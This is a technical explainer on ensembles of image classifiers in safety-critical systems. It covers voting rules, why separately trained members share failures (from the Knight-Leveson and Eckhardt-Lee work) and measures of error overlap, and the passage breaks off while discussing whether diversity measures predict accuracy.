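# Ensembles of Classifiers in Safety-Critical Vision: Shared Failures and the Evidence Reviewers Need

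## What is an ensemble of classifiers, and why might it be safer than one network?

An ensemble of classifiers is a group of trained models, called members, that all perform the same recognition task, together with a rule that combines their outputs into one decision. Engineers who work on dependable software also call a member a "version" or a "channel", and these older terms are still in use. For example, *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes reliability measures for systems in which several networks search for objects. The safety argument for an ensemble is the usual engineering argument for redundancy, that if one member is wrong, the others may be right and outvote it. How much this helps depends on whether the members are wrong on different images.

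In a car, a classifier assigns each traffic sign in the camera image to a type, such as a stop sign or a speed limit. In an aircraft, a network can locate the runway in a forward camera's view during the landing approach. In a hospital, a classifier can sort retinal scans and other medical images by the disease they show.

Reviewers outside the development team examine many of these systems. Aviation authorities, such as the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, certify aircraft and their equipment. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices, and in the European Union designated organisations called notified bodies assess many of them. A national authority must approve road vehicles in Europe. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator can investigate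 and order recalls afterwards.

### What a classifier outputs, and what counts as an error

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and computes one number for each class in a fixed list. In most neural networks, a final step called the softmax function scales these numbers so that they are positive and sum to one, which is why people treat them as probabilities. For a traffic sign, the output might be 0.94 for "speed limit 20", 0.05 for "speed limit 70" and 0.01 spread over the other classes. The class with the highest value is the classifier's answer, and practitioners call that value the classifier's confidence.

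An answer is an error when it differs from the correct class, which in a test is the label people gave the image beforehand. The error rate is the share of test images classified wrongly. It counts all errors equally, although their consequences differ a good deal. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) gives two frequent confusions as examples. Classifying a speed limit of 20 as 70 could make a vehicle accelerate dangerously, while classifying a school crossing as a cycle crossing would still produce a warning.

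A network's output does not show whether its answer is wrong. The confidence value would help if wrong answers came with low confidence, as they tend to when a classifier is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. *h-calibration* (2025) gives the example that about 90% of the images labelled with a confidence of 0.9 should be correct. Modern networks are often poorly calibrated, as *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) showed on several vision and language tasks, and the usual fault is overconfidence. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median confidence above 0.99999 on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, but that median covers right and wrong answers together, so it does not show how confident the errors were. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026) gives more direct but milder evidence from a retinal scan classifier, some of whose errors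 had a confidence between about 0.5 and 0.8 while the true class received less than about 0.3.

Developers can reduce overconfidence after training, commonly by temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant chosen on separate images. The type of network also matters. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites work in which vision transformers, a newer type, were better calibrated than convolutional networks. But calibration only describes averages. Of 1,000 answers with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.99, about ten will be wrong, and the confidence value can't be used to tell which ten. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) examined such errors in classifiers already calibrated by temperature scaling. A second network could expose these errors if it classifies the same images correctly.

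### How the members' outputs become one decision

The combining rule turns the members' outputs into the system's output. Averaging, which the engineering literature calls soft voting, takes the mean of the probabilities that the members give each class and selects the class with the highest mean. In a majority vote, each member casts one vote for its top class, whatever probability it gave that class, and a class wins if it gets more than half of the votes. If three members choose three different classes, no class wins and the system has no output.

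These two rules can disagree on the same image. Suppose two members give a sign 0.55 for "20" and 0.45 for "70", while a third gives 0.05 and 0.95. Majority vote selects 20. The averages are 0.38 for 20 and 0.62 for 70, so averaging selects 70. Averaging has let one confident member override the other two, which corrects the vote if the sign is a 70 but causes an error if it is a 20. Designers can also give members unequal weights. Gao and colleagues derive the weights from an analysis of how likely and how severe each misclassification is, so that members with less dangerous errors count for more.

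A k-out-of-n rule generalises the vote. The system outputs a class only if at least k of the n members select it, so majority vote among three members is a two-out-of-three rule. Unanimity sets k equal to n and normally comes with rejection, where the system withholds a classification if the members differ and passes the case to a fallback or a person. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) tested the smallest such arrangement, two different networks that must agree, so it counted "undecided" outcomes as well as right and wrong ones.

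The rule that combines the classifiers' outputs can itself fail. Boiten (2015), in *Diversity and Adjudication*, warns that a complex rule may defeat the purpose of having several versions, which is a reason to prefer simple voting unless a more elaborate scheme brings a measurable benefit.

### Deep ensembles

The members of an ensemble can differ in many ways, but in the most common kind in current research, they differ only in the random starting values of their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and in the random order in which they see the training images. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes this method. All members share one network design, and each trains separately on the whole training set. The system then averages their probabilities. Because training moves the weights step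 by step from where they started, different starting points lead to different final networks. The paper recommends five members by default.

The three researchers also tried bagging, an older technique that gives each member its own random resample of the training data, but performance fell. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct images, and deep networks generally do better with more data. So the members of a standard deep ensemble learn from the same images and labels, and they differ only because of chance in training.

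Training, memory and computation per image all grow in proportion to the number of members. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) reports that five members improve significantly on one network, while going beyond ten adds little. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) still treats deep ensembles as a strong baseline for estimating uncertainty. This supports a safety case less than it may seem to, because the spread of the members' outputs can be informative on average even when all five share a particular mistake.

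### The arithmetic of independent members

Suppose an ensemble has three members, each wrong on 5% of images, and their errors are independent. Exactly two members are wrong on 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.7125%, of images, where the 3 counts the possible pairs. All three are wrong on 0.05³, or 0.0125%, so at least two are wrong on 0.725%.

Out of 10,000 images, one network would misclassify 500, and the majority of three would misclassify at most 72 or 73. The second figure is a maximum because two wrong members outvote the third only if they choose the same wrong class. With five members, the same calculation gives an error rate of at most 0.116%.

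A k-out-of-n rule also lets the designer choose which kind of error to suppress. For example, three independent members might each decide whether an obstacle is present, and each might miss 5% of obstacles and report an obstacle in 5% of clear scenes.

| Members that must report an obstacle | Obstacles missed | False alarms in clear scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.0125% | 14.26% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.725% | 0.725% |
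| 3 of 3 | 14.26% | 0.0125% |

Plant protection systems can use the rule in the first row of the table. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes two separate channels, either of which can trigger a shutdown regardless of the other. This works where a needless shutdown is expensive but safe. A car that brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there creates a new hazard, so its designers cannot simply adopt the same rule.

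All of these figures assume that the members' errors are independent and that the test images resemble those the system will meet in use. Even when the images are similar, a test result is an estimate from a random sample and may be better or worse than performance on new data, as Seldin (2026) stresses in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. When the images differ, the 5% is the wrong number to start from, and the gap can be very large. In *Assessing the Impact of Diversity on the Resilience of Deep Learning Ensembles*, Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch measured the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, as 75.85% on standard photographs and 34.95% on photographs with a line pattern added.

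Voting offers limited protection against such a shift. If each member's error rate rose from 5% to 20%, a majority of three independent members could be wrong on up to 10.4% of images, about fourteen times the maximum at 5%. In a two-class task, if each member were wrong on 60% of images, the majority would be wrong on 64.8%, more than a single member. Confidence values also become less reliable. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that calibration error tended to rise under changed conditions in every model it tested.

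### Common causes and design diversity

Safety engineers faced the independence problem long before neural networks. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, defines common cause failures as failures of several items, otherwise considered independent, that result from a single cause, and notes that they make redundancy less effective. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also separates the fault from the event that triggers it. In an ensemble of classifiers, the fault might be a wrongly labelled road sign that every member learned from, and the event might be the appearance of that kind of sign on the road. *Taxonomy for Common-Cause Failure Vulnerability and Mitigation* (Wood, Korsah and colleagues, 2015) explains that the joint probability of dependent failures can't be found by multiplying their individual probabilities, which is how the 0.0125% above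 was calculated.

Running identical copies of one network does not protect against a design fault, because every copy contains it. Two identical networks should produce identical outputs, so comparing them reveals only hardware faults, such as a memory bit flipped by radiation. To address design faults, engineers developed design diversity, the use of different designs to perform the same function. In software, it goes back to two proposals that *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) dates to 1975 and 1985. In the later one, N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a voting mechanism compares the results. Managers may leave the differences to chance or enforce them, for instance by requiring different algorithms.

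Separate development removes some common causes of failure, such as one team copying another's mistake, but it doesn't remove errors in the shared specification or, for classifiers, in shared training data. Even when the teams have nothing in common, their failures tend to be correlated, because some inputs are harder than others and tend to be hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee showed this in 1985 with a model that Littlewood and colleagues explain in detail.

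Suppose 90% of images are so easy that no member misclassifies them, and each member is wrong on half of the remaining 10%, as if by separate coin tosses. Each member's error rate is still 5%. But two or more of the three are now wrong on half of the hard images, which is 5% of all images, so the vote may gain nothing over one network. All three are wrong on 1.25% of images, a hundred times the figure for independent members. The members don't influence each other, but an error by one is evidence that the image is hard, so the others are more likely to be wrong too. In general, the probability that two such members are both wrong is the square of their average error rate plus the variance of difficulty across images, here 0.0025 + 0.0225 = 0.025. Their errors are independent only if that variance is zero, meaning that every image is equally hard.

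None of this makes redundancy worthless. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), 48 programs written by AI coding agents did not fail independently, yet majority votes among three of them cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131 on a million inputs. The benefit was real and far smaller than multiplication would have promised. (Separately trained image classifiers also tend to share errors.)

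Enforced diversity can in principle do better than chance differences, if it makes different inputs hard for different members. But enforcing it can weaken other safeguards. Littlewood and colleagues recount that Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because the necessary separation would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps protect against errors in the requirements. Some differences are also not useful. Under guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Wood and colleagues cite, a different manufacturer's name is generally not sufficient proof that equipment is diverse.

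Designers have less direct control with neural networks. Rosales and colleagues warn that people commonly mistake independent development for design diversity. They point out that in deep learning the relevant choices result from the architecture, the data and the training method, rather than from a person's explicit decisions. An engineer can require a second architecture, but must test the members on the same images to establish whether they fail on different ones.

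## Why do separately trained classifiers fail on the same images?

Separately trained classifiers fail on the same images because some images are hard for all of them, and because the classifiers usually share training data, labels and equipment. Software engineers found the same effect in conventional programs in the 1980s, and the theory they developed to explain it applies to neural networks with little change.

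### An experiment with 27 programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment testing whether independently written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million new cases and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results on a case differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference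 program.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 0.97% of cases. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 126 of the million cases. They did so on 1,255, including two cases on which eight programs failed. The total of 1,255 was about 100 standard deviations above the expected value, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

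Programs written far apart still failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one program from Irvine failed in every one of those cases. The Irvine program failed only 936 times in total, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3.

*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) later examined the faults in these 27 programs. Programs with the same mistake did not always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when numerical precision is limited. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times. Other faults looked unrelated, and were sometimes in quite different parts of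 the programs, but still caused failures on the same inputs.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph sharply criticized the experiment. They argued that the programmers had followed no disciplined development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the task was too small to allow much diversity. They also claimed that their own experiments had given different results. Joseph also objected to the counting, arguing that a voting system produces a wrong result only if the versions make similar errors, because otherwise they disagree.

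In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, and that they could find no test of independence in the UCLA work. A NASA-led experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, did test independence, using 20 programs and 921,000 inputs. According to Knight and Leveson, the group included Kelly and reached the same conclusion they had. They replied to Joseph that a system also fails if it gives no output when it should. His objection is stronger for an ensemble of classifiers that can pass disputed images to a person, because members that choose different wrong classes trigger a rejection, and only failures in which they choose the same wrong class go unnoticed.

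Knight and Leveson claimed less than some of their critics suggested. They rejected the assumption that failures are independent for one application, with short programs written by students, and they did not conclude that voting was useless. The average failure rate fell from about 700 per million cases for a single program to about 40 per million for groups of three. If failures had been independent, the rate for groups of three would have been about one per million.

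### How uneven difficulty creates correlation

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) derives the effect of uneven difficulty from a model of all the versions of a program that a development process could produce. For a deep ensemble, the versions are all the networks that one training procedure could produce from different random starting values. The share of these networks that misclassify image x, written θ(x), measures how hard the image is for networks trained this way.

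If a developer picks two members at random, each is wrong on image x with probability θ(x). The picks are independent, so both are wrong on that image with probability θ(x)². To get the figures for the whole system, we average over the images it will meet, giving common images more weight than rare ones. With E for this average and Var for the variance:

Probability that one member is wrong = E[θ]

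Probability that both are wrong = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The last step rearranges the definition of variance. Var(θ) is the amount by which the probability that both members fail exceeds what it would be if they failed independently. Variance can't be negative, so two members from the same process fail together, on average, at least as often as independent members would.

Suppose that θ, the probability that a member misclassifies a given image, is 0.01 for 90% of images and 0.41 for the other 10%. The average error rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41, or 5%. Both members are wrong on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or 1.69%, of images. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 0.25%. In a test on 10,000 images, we would therefore expect 169 joint failures instead of 25. If one member is wrong, the chance that the other is wrong too rises from 5% to about 34%, because most errors occur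 on the hard images.

Larger ensembles gain little in this example. At least two of three members are wrong on 3.69% of images, and at least three of five are wrong on 3.35%. If the members failed independently, these figures would be 0.725% and 0.116%.

Ensemble members that are rarely wrong may still be wrong on the same few images. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with an invented case in which the average version fails on two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than 10% of the possible versions to fail. A designer who assumed independent failures would use five versions to bring the failure probability of a majority vote below one in a billion, but the uneven difficulty of the inputs makes 17 necessary. If some inputs cause more than half of the possible versions to fail, adding members makes a wrong majority more likely on those inputs. As the ensemble grows, its failure rate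 then approaches the share of such inputs instead of zero.

Eckhardt and Lee assume that the versions are picked independently at random. This is debatable for human programmers, who may have attended the same courses, but it fits deep ensembles rather well, because a computer draws each member's starting values independently. Every member trains on the same data, so θ already includes the effect of any fault in that data. For a type of sign that is consistently mislabeled in the training set, θ could be close to 1.

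The formula gives an average over all the pairs that a process could produce. A particular pair can do better, and its two members might even fail on separate images. The developer therefore has to test the members that will be used in the system.

### Members from different development methods

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, to versions from different development methods. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ_A for method A and θ_B for method B. Both members are wrong on image x with probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x), and averaging over images gives:

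Probability that both are wrong = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if images that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair fails together less often than independent members would. Littlewood reached the same result in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* for hardware whose failure probability varies with its operating environment.

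The result in the example above depends heavily on how much the methods' hard images overlap. Suppose that 10% of images are hard for each method, with the same values of 0.41 and 0.01 as before, but that these images may differ between methods.

| Share of A's hard images that are also hard for B | Images on which both members are wrong |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.69% |
| 50% | 0.89% |
| 10% | 0.25% |
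| 0% | 0.09% |

Even if the methods share only half of their hard images, joint failures are more than three times as frequent as under independence. The overlap has to fall to 10% to match independence. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that versions required to use different methods are no longer certain to do worse than independent ones, but the outcome depends entirely on the covariance. The model cannot be used to predict which two methods will have a low covariance. At night, a network that uses visible light and another that uses infrared might have difficulty with different scenes, but if both learned from labels by the same annotators, they could still share every labelling mistake.

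### Common causes in image recognition

Some images do not contain enough information for any classifier to label them reliably. A distant speed limit sign, for example, may be so blurred that a 20 and a 70 look the same. People also tend to find the same things difficult. When Knight and Leveson asked their programmers which parts of the task were hardest, the answers were very similar.

If the training data contains wrong labels, every member can learn the same mistake from them. If the test labels contain that mistake too, the members' wrong answers are scored as correct, and the shared failure remains hidden. Similarly, Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their experiment could not have detected a fault common to all 27 programs and the reference program. Isolated errors in the test labels can instead make the members appear to fail together on an image they all classified correctly.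 Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 6% of the labels are wrong in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Before counting shared failures, a developer should therefore have people check the labels of the images that all members seem to get wrong.

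Classifiers trained on the same images have the same gaps. If the training set contains no snow-covered signs, no member of the ensemble has had the chance to learn what they look like. But some classifiers trained on the same data share more errors than others. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained seven classifiers of different kinds on the same CIFAR-10 images. The errors of two small convolutional networks were highly correlated with each other but only weakly with those of the other models, such as decision-tree methods and simpler neural networks. The study used only 2,000 training images and 500 test images, and the researchers did not try to make the models accurate. Their results suggest that similar algorithms increase the overlap, but the size of the effect could be quite different in a well-trained system.

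Many developers save time and data by starting from a pretrained backbone, a large network that has already learned general visual features from another collection of images, and training a small final part for their own task. If the backbone produces nearly the same features for two kinds of sign, no final part built on it can reliably tell them apart. Li and colleagues tested eight backbones on four image collections and found that the choice of backbone affected the error rate in similar ways across the collections. For example, two backbones of the VGG design consistently gave fewer errors than two of the ResNet design. This is evidence that classifiers inherit strengths and weaknesses from a backbone. It does not establish that two classifiers with the same backbone fail on the same images, because the researchers compared average error rates on different collections.

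Backgrounds are another source of shared errors. If most training photographs of cows show grass, grass helps predict the label "cow", and separately trained networks can all come to rely on it. These networks may then all misclassify a cow on a beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, studied a related problem using images from wildlife cameras, each fixed in one place so that its background hardly changed. Classifiers performed very well at locations included in their training data and poorly at new ones.

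Members that share a camera can all fail because of dirt on the lens or glare from a low sun. Preprocessing, the software that crops, resizes and corrects an image before classification, can also cause shared failures, for example by cropping out half of a sign for every member. Small differences in the input sometimes help. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ammann and Knight slightly changed inputs that had made the 1986 programs fail. The chance that a program failed again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. A second camera at a different angle may therefore prevent some shared failures, but it can't be relied on to prevent them all.

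Finally, the list of classes may be faulty. If it has no class for a newly introduced sign, every member of the ensemble has to assign that sign to one of the classes it knows. Members also fail together if the specification puts two signs that require different actions into one class. Knight and Leveson had largely excluded this kind of cause by using a specification that an earlier experiment had helped to correct, and they attributed none of the common faults to the specification. Their programs still failed together, which suggests that a careful class definition is necessary but will not make members independent.

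### Measured agreement between vision models

Two accurate classifiers agree on most images because both are usually right. If each is right on 95% of images, they must both be right on at least 90%. Researchers therefore compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania and colleagues (2019) found that networks that competed on ImageNet agreed considerably more than expected from their accuracies. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found that convolutional networks with different architectures made remarkably consistent errors, but that their consistency with people was little better than chance. If the networks had failed together mainly because the images were ambiguous, people should have had trouble with the same ones. Something in how the networks learn, or in what they learn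 from, must therefore account for much of the overlap. The 2020 study used altered images, such as silhouettes, so the finding may not hold to the same degree for ordinary photographs.

More recent evidence comes from vision-language models, which generate text answers to questions about images. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 of these models from eight families. Models in a family have related architectures and training, and often come from one developer. On 20,001 questions about photographs from the VQAv2 dataset, the correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. Choosing models from different families therefore reduced the correlation, but most of it remained.

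Bugaud also calculated an effective dimensionality for the group, which would be 17 if the models' scores were uncorrelated and 1 if they were perfectly correlated. It was 2.86 on VQAv2 and between 2.49 and 3.59 across the study's three question sets. All 17 models were wrong on 1.1% of the VQAv2 questions, whereas independent models with the same accuracies would almost never all fail on the same question. Some of the questions that all 17 missed may have had poor reference answers.

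The benefit of voting was correspondingly small. A vote weighted toward the more accurate models answered 86.70% of VQAv2 questions correctly, compared with 86.29% for the best single model. On GQA, which tests reasoning about the objects in a scene, the vote did slightly worse than the best single model (64.02% versus 64.25%). Voting among eight models, one from each family, worked almost as well as voting among all 17 on VQAv2 and equally well on GQA.

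Bugaud highlights questions he calls "misleading", which the majority vote got wrong although the best model was correct. The vote's 0% accuracy on these questions follows from that definition. Their frequency, which ranged from 1.5% to 6.5% depending on the question set, is more informative. The choice of models also influenced the results. Five of the 17 models belonged to one family, and some of them were differently fine-tuned versions of the same model.

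These numbers do not transfer directly to a traffic sign classifier. Answering a question involves language as well as vision, so models can share an error because they misread the question or phrase a correct answer in an unexpected way. VQAv2 also gives partial credit, depending on how many of ten human annotators gave the same answer, so its correlations are between scores rather than records of right and wrong. GQA accepts only exact matches, which makes it closer to classification, and its correlations were even higher, at 0.73 within families and 0.58 across them. But the models got 36% to 59% of GQA questions wrong, far more than anyone would accept from a safety-critical classifier, and the correlation may be quite different when errors are rare.

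Image classifiers probably follow the same pattern, in which models with a common origin share more errors than unrelated ones, but unrelated models still share many. Mania, Geirhos and their colleagues found substantial overlap in the errors of image classifiers, including some with different architectures. A developer who combines two networks from different suppliers should therefore expect the networks' errors to be somewhat correlated.

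## How is the overlap between members' errors measured?

Developers measure overlap by running every member on the same labelled images and counting how many members are wrong on each image. For two members, the counts fill a table with four cells. In the invented example below, members A and B classify 10,000 images of traffic signs, and each is wrong on 500 of them.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
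| **A right** | 9,310 | 190 |
| **A wrong** | 190 | 310 |

If the two members failed independently, they would share only about 25 failures instead of 310.

### Measures for a pair of members

There are many ways to turn these four counts into one number. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) studied ten measures, including double fault, disagreement, ρ and Q. Coverage and certainty come from later work on ensembles of learned models.

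| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Double-fault rate | 310 / 10,000 | 3.1% |
| Disagreement | (190 + 190) / 10,000 | 3.8% |
| Error correlation (ρ) | (9,310 × 310 − 190 × 190) / (9,500 × 500) | 0.60 |
| Yule's Q | (9,310 × 310 − 190 × 190) / (9,310 × 310 + 190 × 190) | 0.975 |
| Error-consistency kappa | (0.962 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) | 0.60 |
| Coverage | 1 − 310 / 10,000 | 96.9% |
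| Certainty | 1 − (190 + 190 + 310) / 10,000 | 93.1% |

The double-fault rate is the share of images that both members get wrong. It is the measure most directly relevant to safety, because a rule that picks one of the two answers can't be right on any of these images. But it depends on how often each member is wrong as well as on how much their errors overlap. Two members with independent errors would have a double-fault rate of 3.1% if each were wrong on 17.6% of images.

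Disagreement is the share of images on which exactly one member is right. If both members had been right on the 310 images they both got wrong, the number both got right would rise to 9,620, but disagreement would still be 3.8%, so disagreement alone doesn't measure shared failures.

The error correlation ρ is 1 if both members are wrong on exactly the same images, 0 if their errors are uncorrelated, and negative if they tend to fail on different images. It doesn't measure how often the members are wrong. Swapping all right and wrong answers would leave ρ at 0.60, but both members would then be wrong on 93.1% of images.

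Yule's Q has the same sign as ρ but is usually larger, and it reaches 1 as soon as one member shares all of its errors with the other. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, one program failed whenever a certain other program did. Q for that pair is 1, while ρ is 0.59. Kuncheva and Whitaker recommended Q, partly because it is easy to calculate. But Q is already close to 1 when the overlap is large, so it rises little if the overlap grows. If A and B shared all 500 errors instead of 310, Q would rise from 0.975 to 1 and ρ from 0.60 to 1.

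Error-consistency kappa measures how much more often the members are both right or both wrong than they would be if their errors were independent. Here the members match in this way on 96.2% of images, and independent members with these error rates would match on 90.5%. Kappa divides the excess over 90.5% by the largest excess possible. It equals ρ when both members have the same error rate and is otherwise lower, as for the two programs above, where it is 0.51.

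Coverage is the share of images on which at least one member is right, and certainty is the share on which all of them are. High certainty can mean that the members are accurate or merely that they are alike. Two copies of A would have a certainty of 95%, higher than that of A and B together, but would provide no redundancy.

Once the two error rates are known, one more count determines all seven values in the table, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. For example, disagreement is twice the difference between the error rate and the double-fault rate, or 2 × (5% − 3.1%). *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), an audit of voting among language models, recommends treating such measures as algebraically coupled. If a developer publishes the four counts, readers can calculate any of these measures themselves.

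### Same-class failures

None of these measures depends on which wrong class a member chose. Suppose that A and B give the same wrong class on 250 of their 310 shared failures and different wrong classes on the other 60. If the system rejects an image whenever the two answers differ, it rejects those 60 and the 380 images on which only one member is right, for a total of 440. It accepts the other 9,560 and misclassifies 250 of them, or 2.6%.

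Same-class failures need their own count because the correlation can fall without reducing them. If a developer replaced B with a network that made the same number of errors but no longer shared the 60 other failures with A, the correlation would fall from 0.60 to 0.47, but the system would still accept the same 250 wrong answers. In a task with two classes, such as "obstacle" and "no obstacle", every shared failure is a same-class failure. With more classes, the proportion depends on which classes look alike, so the developer has to measure it from the members' answers.

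### From correlation to joint failures

The correlation also gives the rate of joint failures directly. Let each member's error indicator be 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let both members have the error rate p. Each indicator then has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The product of the two indicators is 1 only if both members are wrong, so its average is the probability of a joint failure, and the covariance is that probability minus p². Since ρ is the covariance divided by the variance:

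P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

For A and B, the probability that both are wrong is 0.0025 + 0.60 × 0.0475 = 0.031, 12.4 times the 0.0025 expected if their errors were independent. In the earlier example of uneven difficulty, where both members were wrong on 1.69% of images, ρ was about 0.30.

The same correlation increases joint failures by a larger factor when errors are rarer. With ρ at 0.60, joint failures are about 60 times as frequent as under independence if each member is wrong on 1% of images, and about 600 times if each is wrong on 0.1%. When errors are rare, the joint failure rate is roughly ρ times the error rate of one member. Even a correlation of 0.05 makes joint failures about 51 times as frequent as under independence at an error rate of 0.1%. Such a pair would fail together about once in 20,000 images, so a test on 10,000 could easily show no joint failure.

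### The effective number of members

For larger ensembles, researchers often convert the average correlation between pairs into an effective number of members:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula describes the share of members that are wrong on an image. With n independent members, each wrong with probability p, the variance of this share is p(1 − p)/n. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by the factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The effective number is the number of independent members that would give the same variance. With ρ at 0.60, two members count as 1.25, five as 1.47 and ten as 1.56. At this correlation, the effective number cannot exceed 1/0.60, or 1.67, however many members the ensemble has.

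The derivation assumes that all members have the same error rate and all pairs the same correlation. Real members differ, so using their average correlation gives an approximation. Equal variance also doesn't imply equal accuracy. In the first section's example, three members are each wrong on half of the hard images and on no others. Their ρ is 0.47 and their effective number is 1.54, yet the majority vote can be wrong as often as a single member.

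Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, give the same warning about language models that judge which of two texts is better. Ten such judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and an effective number of about 3.5. On 400 comparisons, a mixed group of eleven models had an effective number of 3.83, and its majority was right 91.5% of the time. Three of the most capable models, from different companies, had an effective number of only 1.41, but they were accurate enough individually that their majority did better, at 93.3%.

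Hossain and colleagues also calculate a version of the effective number from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which describe how the variation in the members' errors divides among independent patterns. They divide the square of the eigenvalues' sum by the sum of their squares. For A and B, the eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, so the result is 4 / 2.72, or 1.47 instead of 1.25. This version accounts for differences between pairs, for example when members fall into families. But because it squares each correlation, negative correlations lower the result just as positive ones do, and when correlations are positive the result is higher than with the other formula. If every pair has the same correlation, it equals n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²). An effective number is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer states the formula.

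A third version, the Vendi score, needs no labels, so it cannot distinguish agreement on right answers from agreement on wrong ones. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes it as the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities between members.

### Failures common to all members

An average over pairs does not determine how often three or more members fail together. Suppose a third member, C, is also wrong on 500 images and shares 310 failures with A and 310 with B. Every pair now has a correlation of 0.60, and the effective number is 1.36. The failures can still be arranged in very different ways:

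| Members wrong | Pairs share the same 310 images | Pairs share different images where possible |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 310 | 120 |
| Exactly two | 0 | 570 |
| Exactly one | 570 | 0 |
| None | 9,120 | 9,310 |

If every pair of members shares errors on the same images, a majority vote is wrong on at most 310 images. If the pairs share errors on different images, the vote can be wrong on 690, more than the 500 errors of a single member. A system that needs only one correct member, such as a shutdown system with separate channels, does better in the second case, where it fails on 120 images instead of 310.

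A low average correlation can also hide a group of images that every member gets wrong. Suppose that each member is wrong on 500 of 10,000 images, that 50 of these errors are shared by all members, and that the rest are independent. The correlation is only about 0.10, but the majority is wrong on those 50 images (0.5%) however many members vote. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the average measured correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable.

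Sharkey and Sharkey (1997) avoid this problem in *Combining diverse neural nets* by grading an ensemble on its coincident failures. In the best grade, no two members ever fail on the same input. In the second, the majority is always right. In the third, at least one member is right for every input, and in the lowest, all members fail together on some inputs. A and B belong in the lowest grade. The grades are too coarse to compare two imperfect ensembles. For that, a developer needs a count of the images on which no members are wrong, one is wrong, two are wrong and so on.

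### Do these measures predict accuracy?

If diversity measures predicted accuracy, developers could choose members by maximising one of them. Kuncheva and Whitaker tested this by calculating the rank correlation between each of their ten measures and the gain from majority voting. The correlation is 1 if the measure ranks the ensembles in the same order as the gain does, and −1 if it ranks them in the opposite order. In computer-generated data, where all members were about equally accurate and all pairs about equally dependent, the rank correlations with the gain over the best member were between 0.94 and 0.99 in absolute value.

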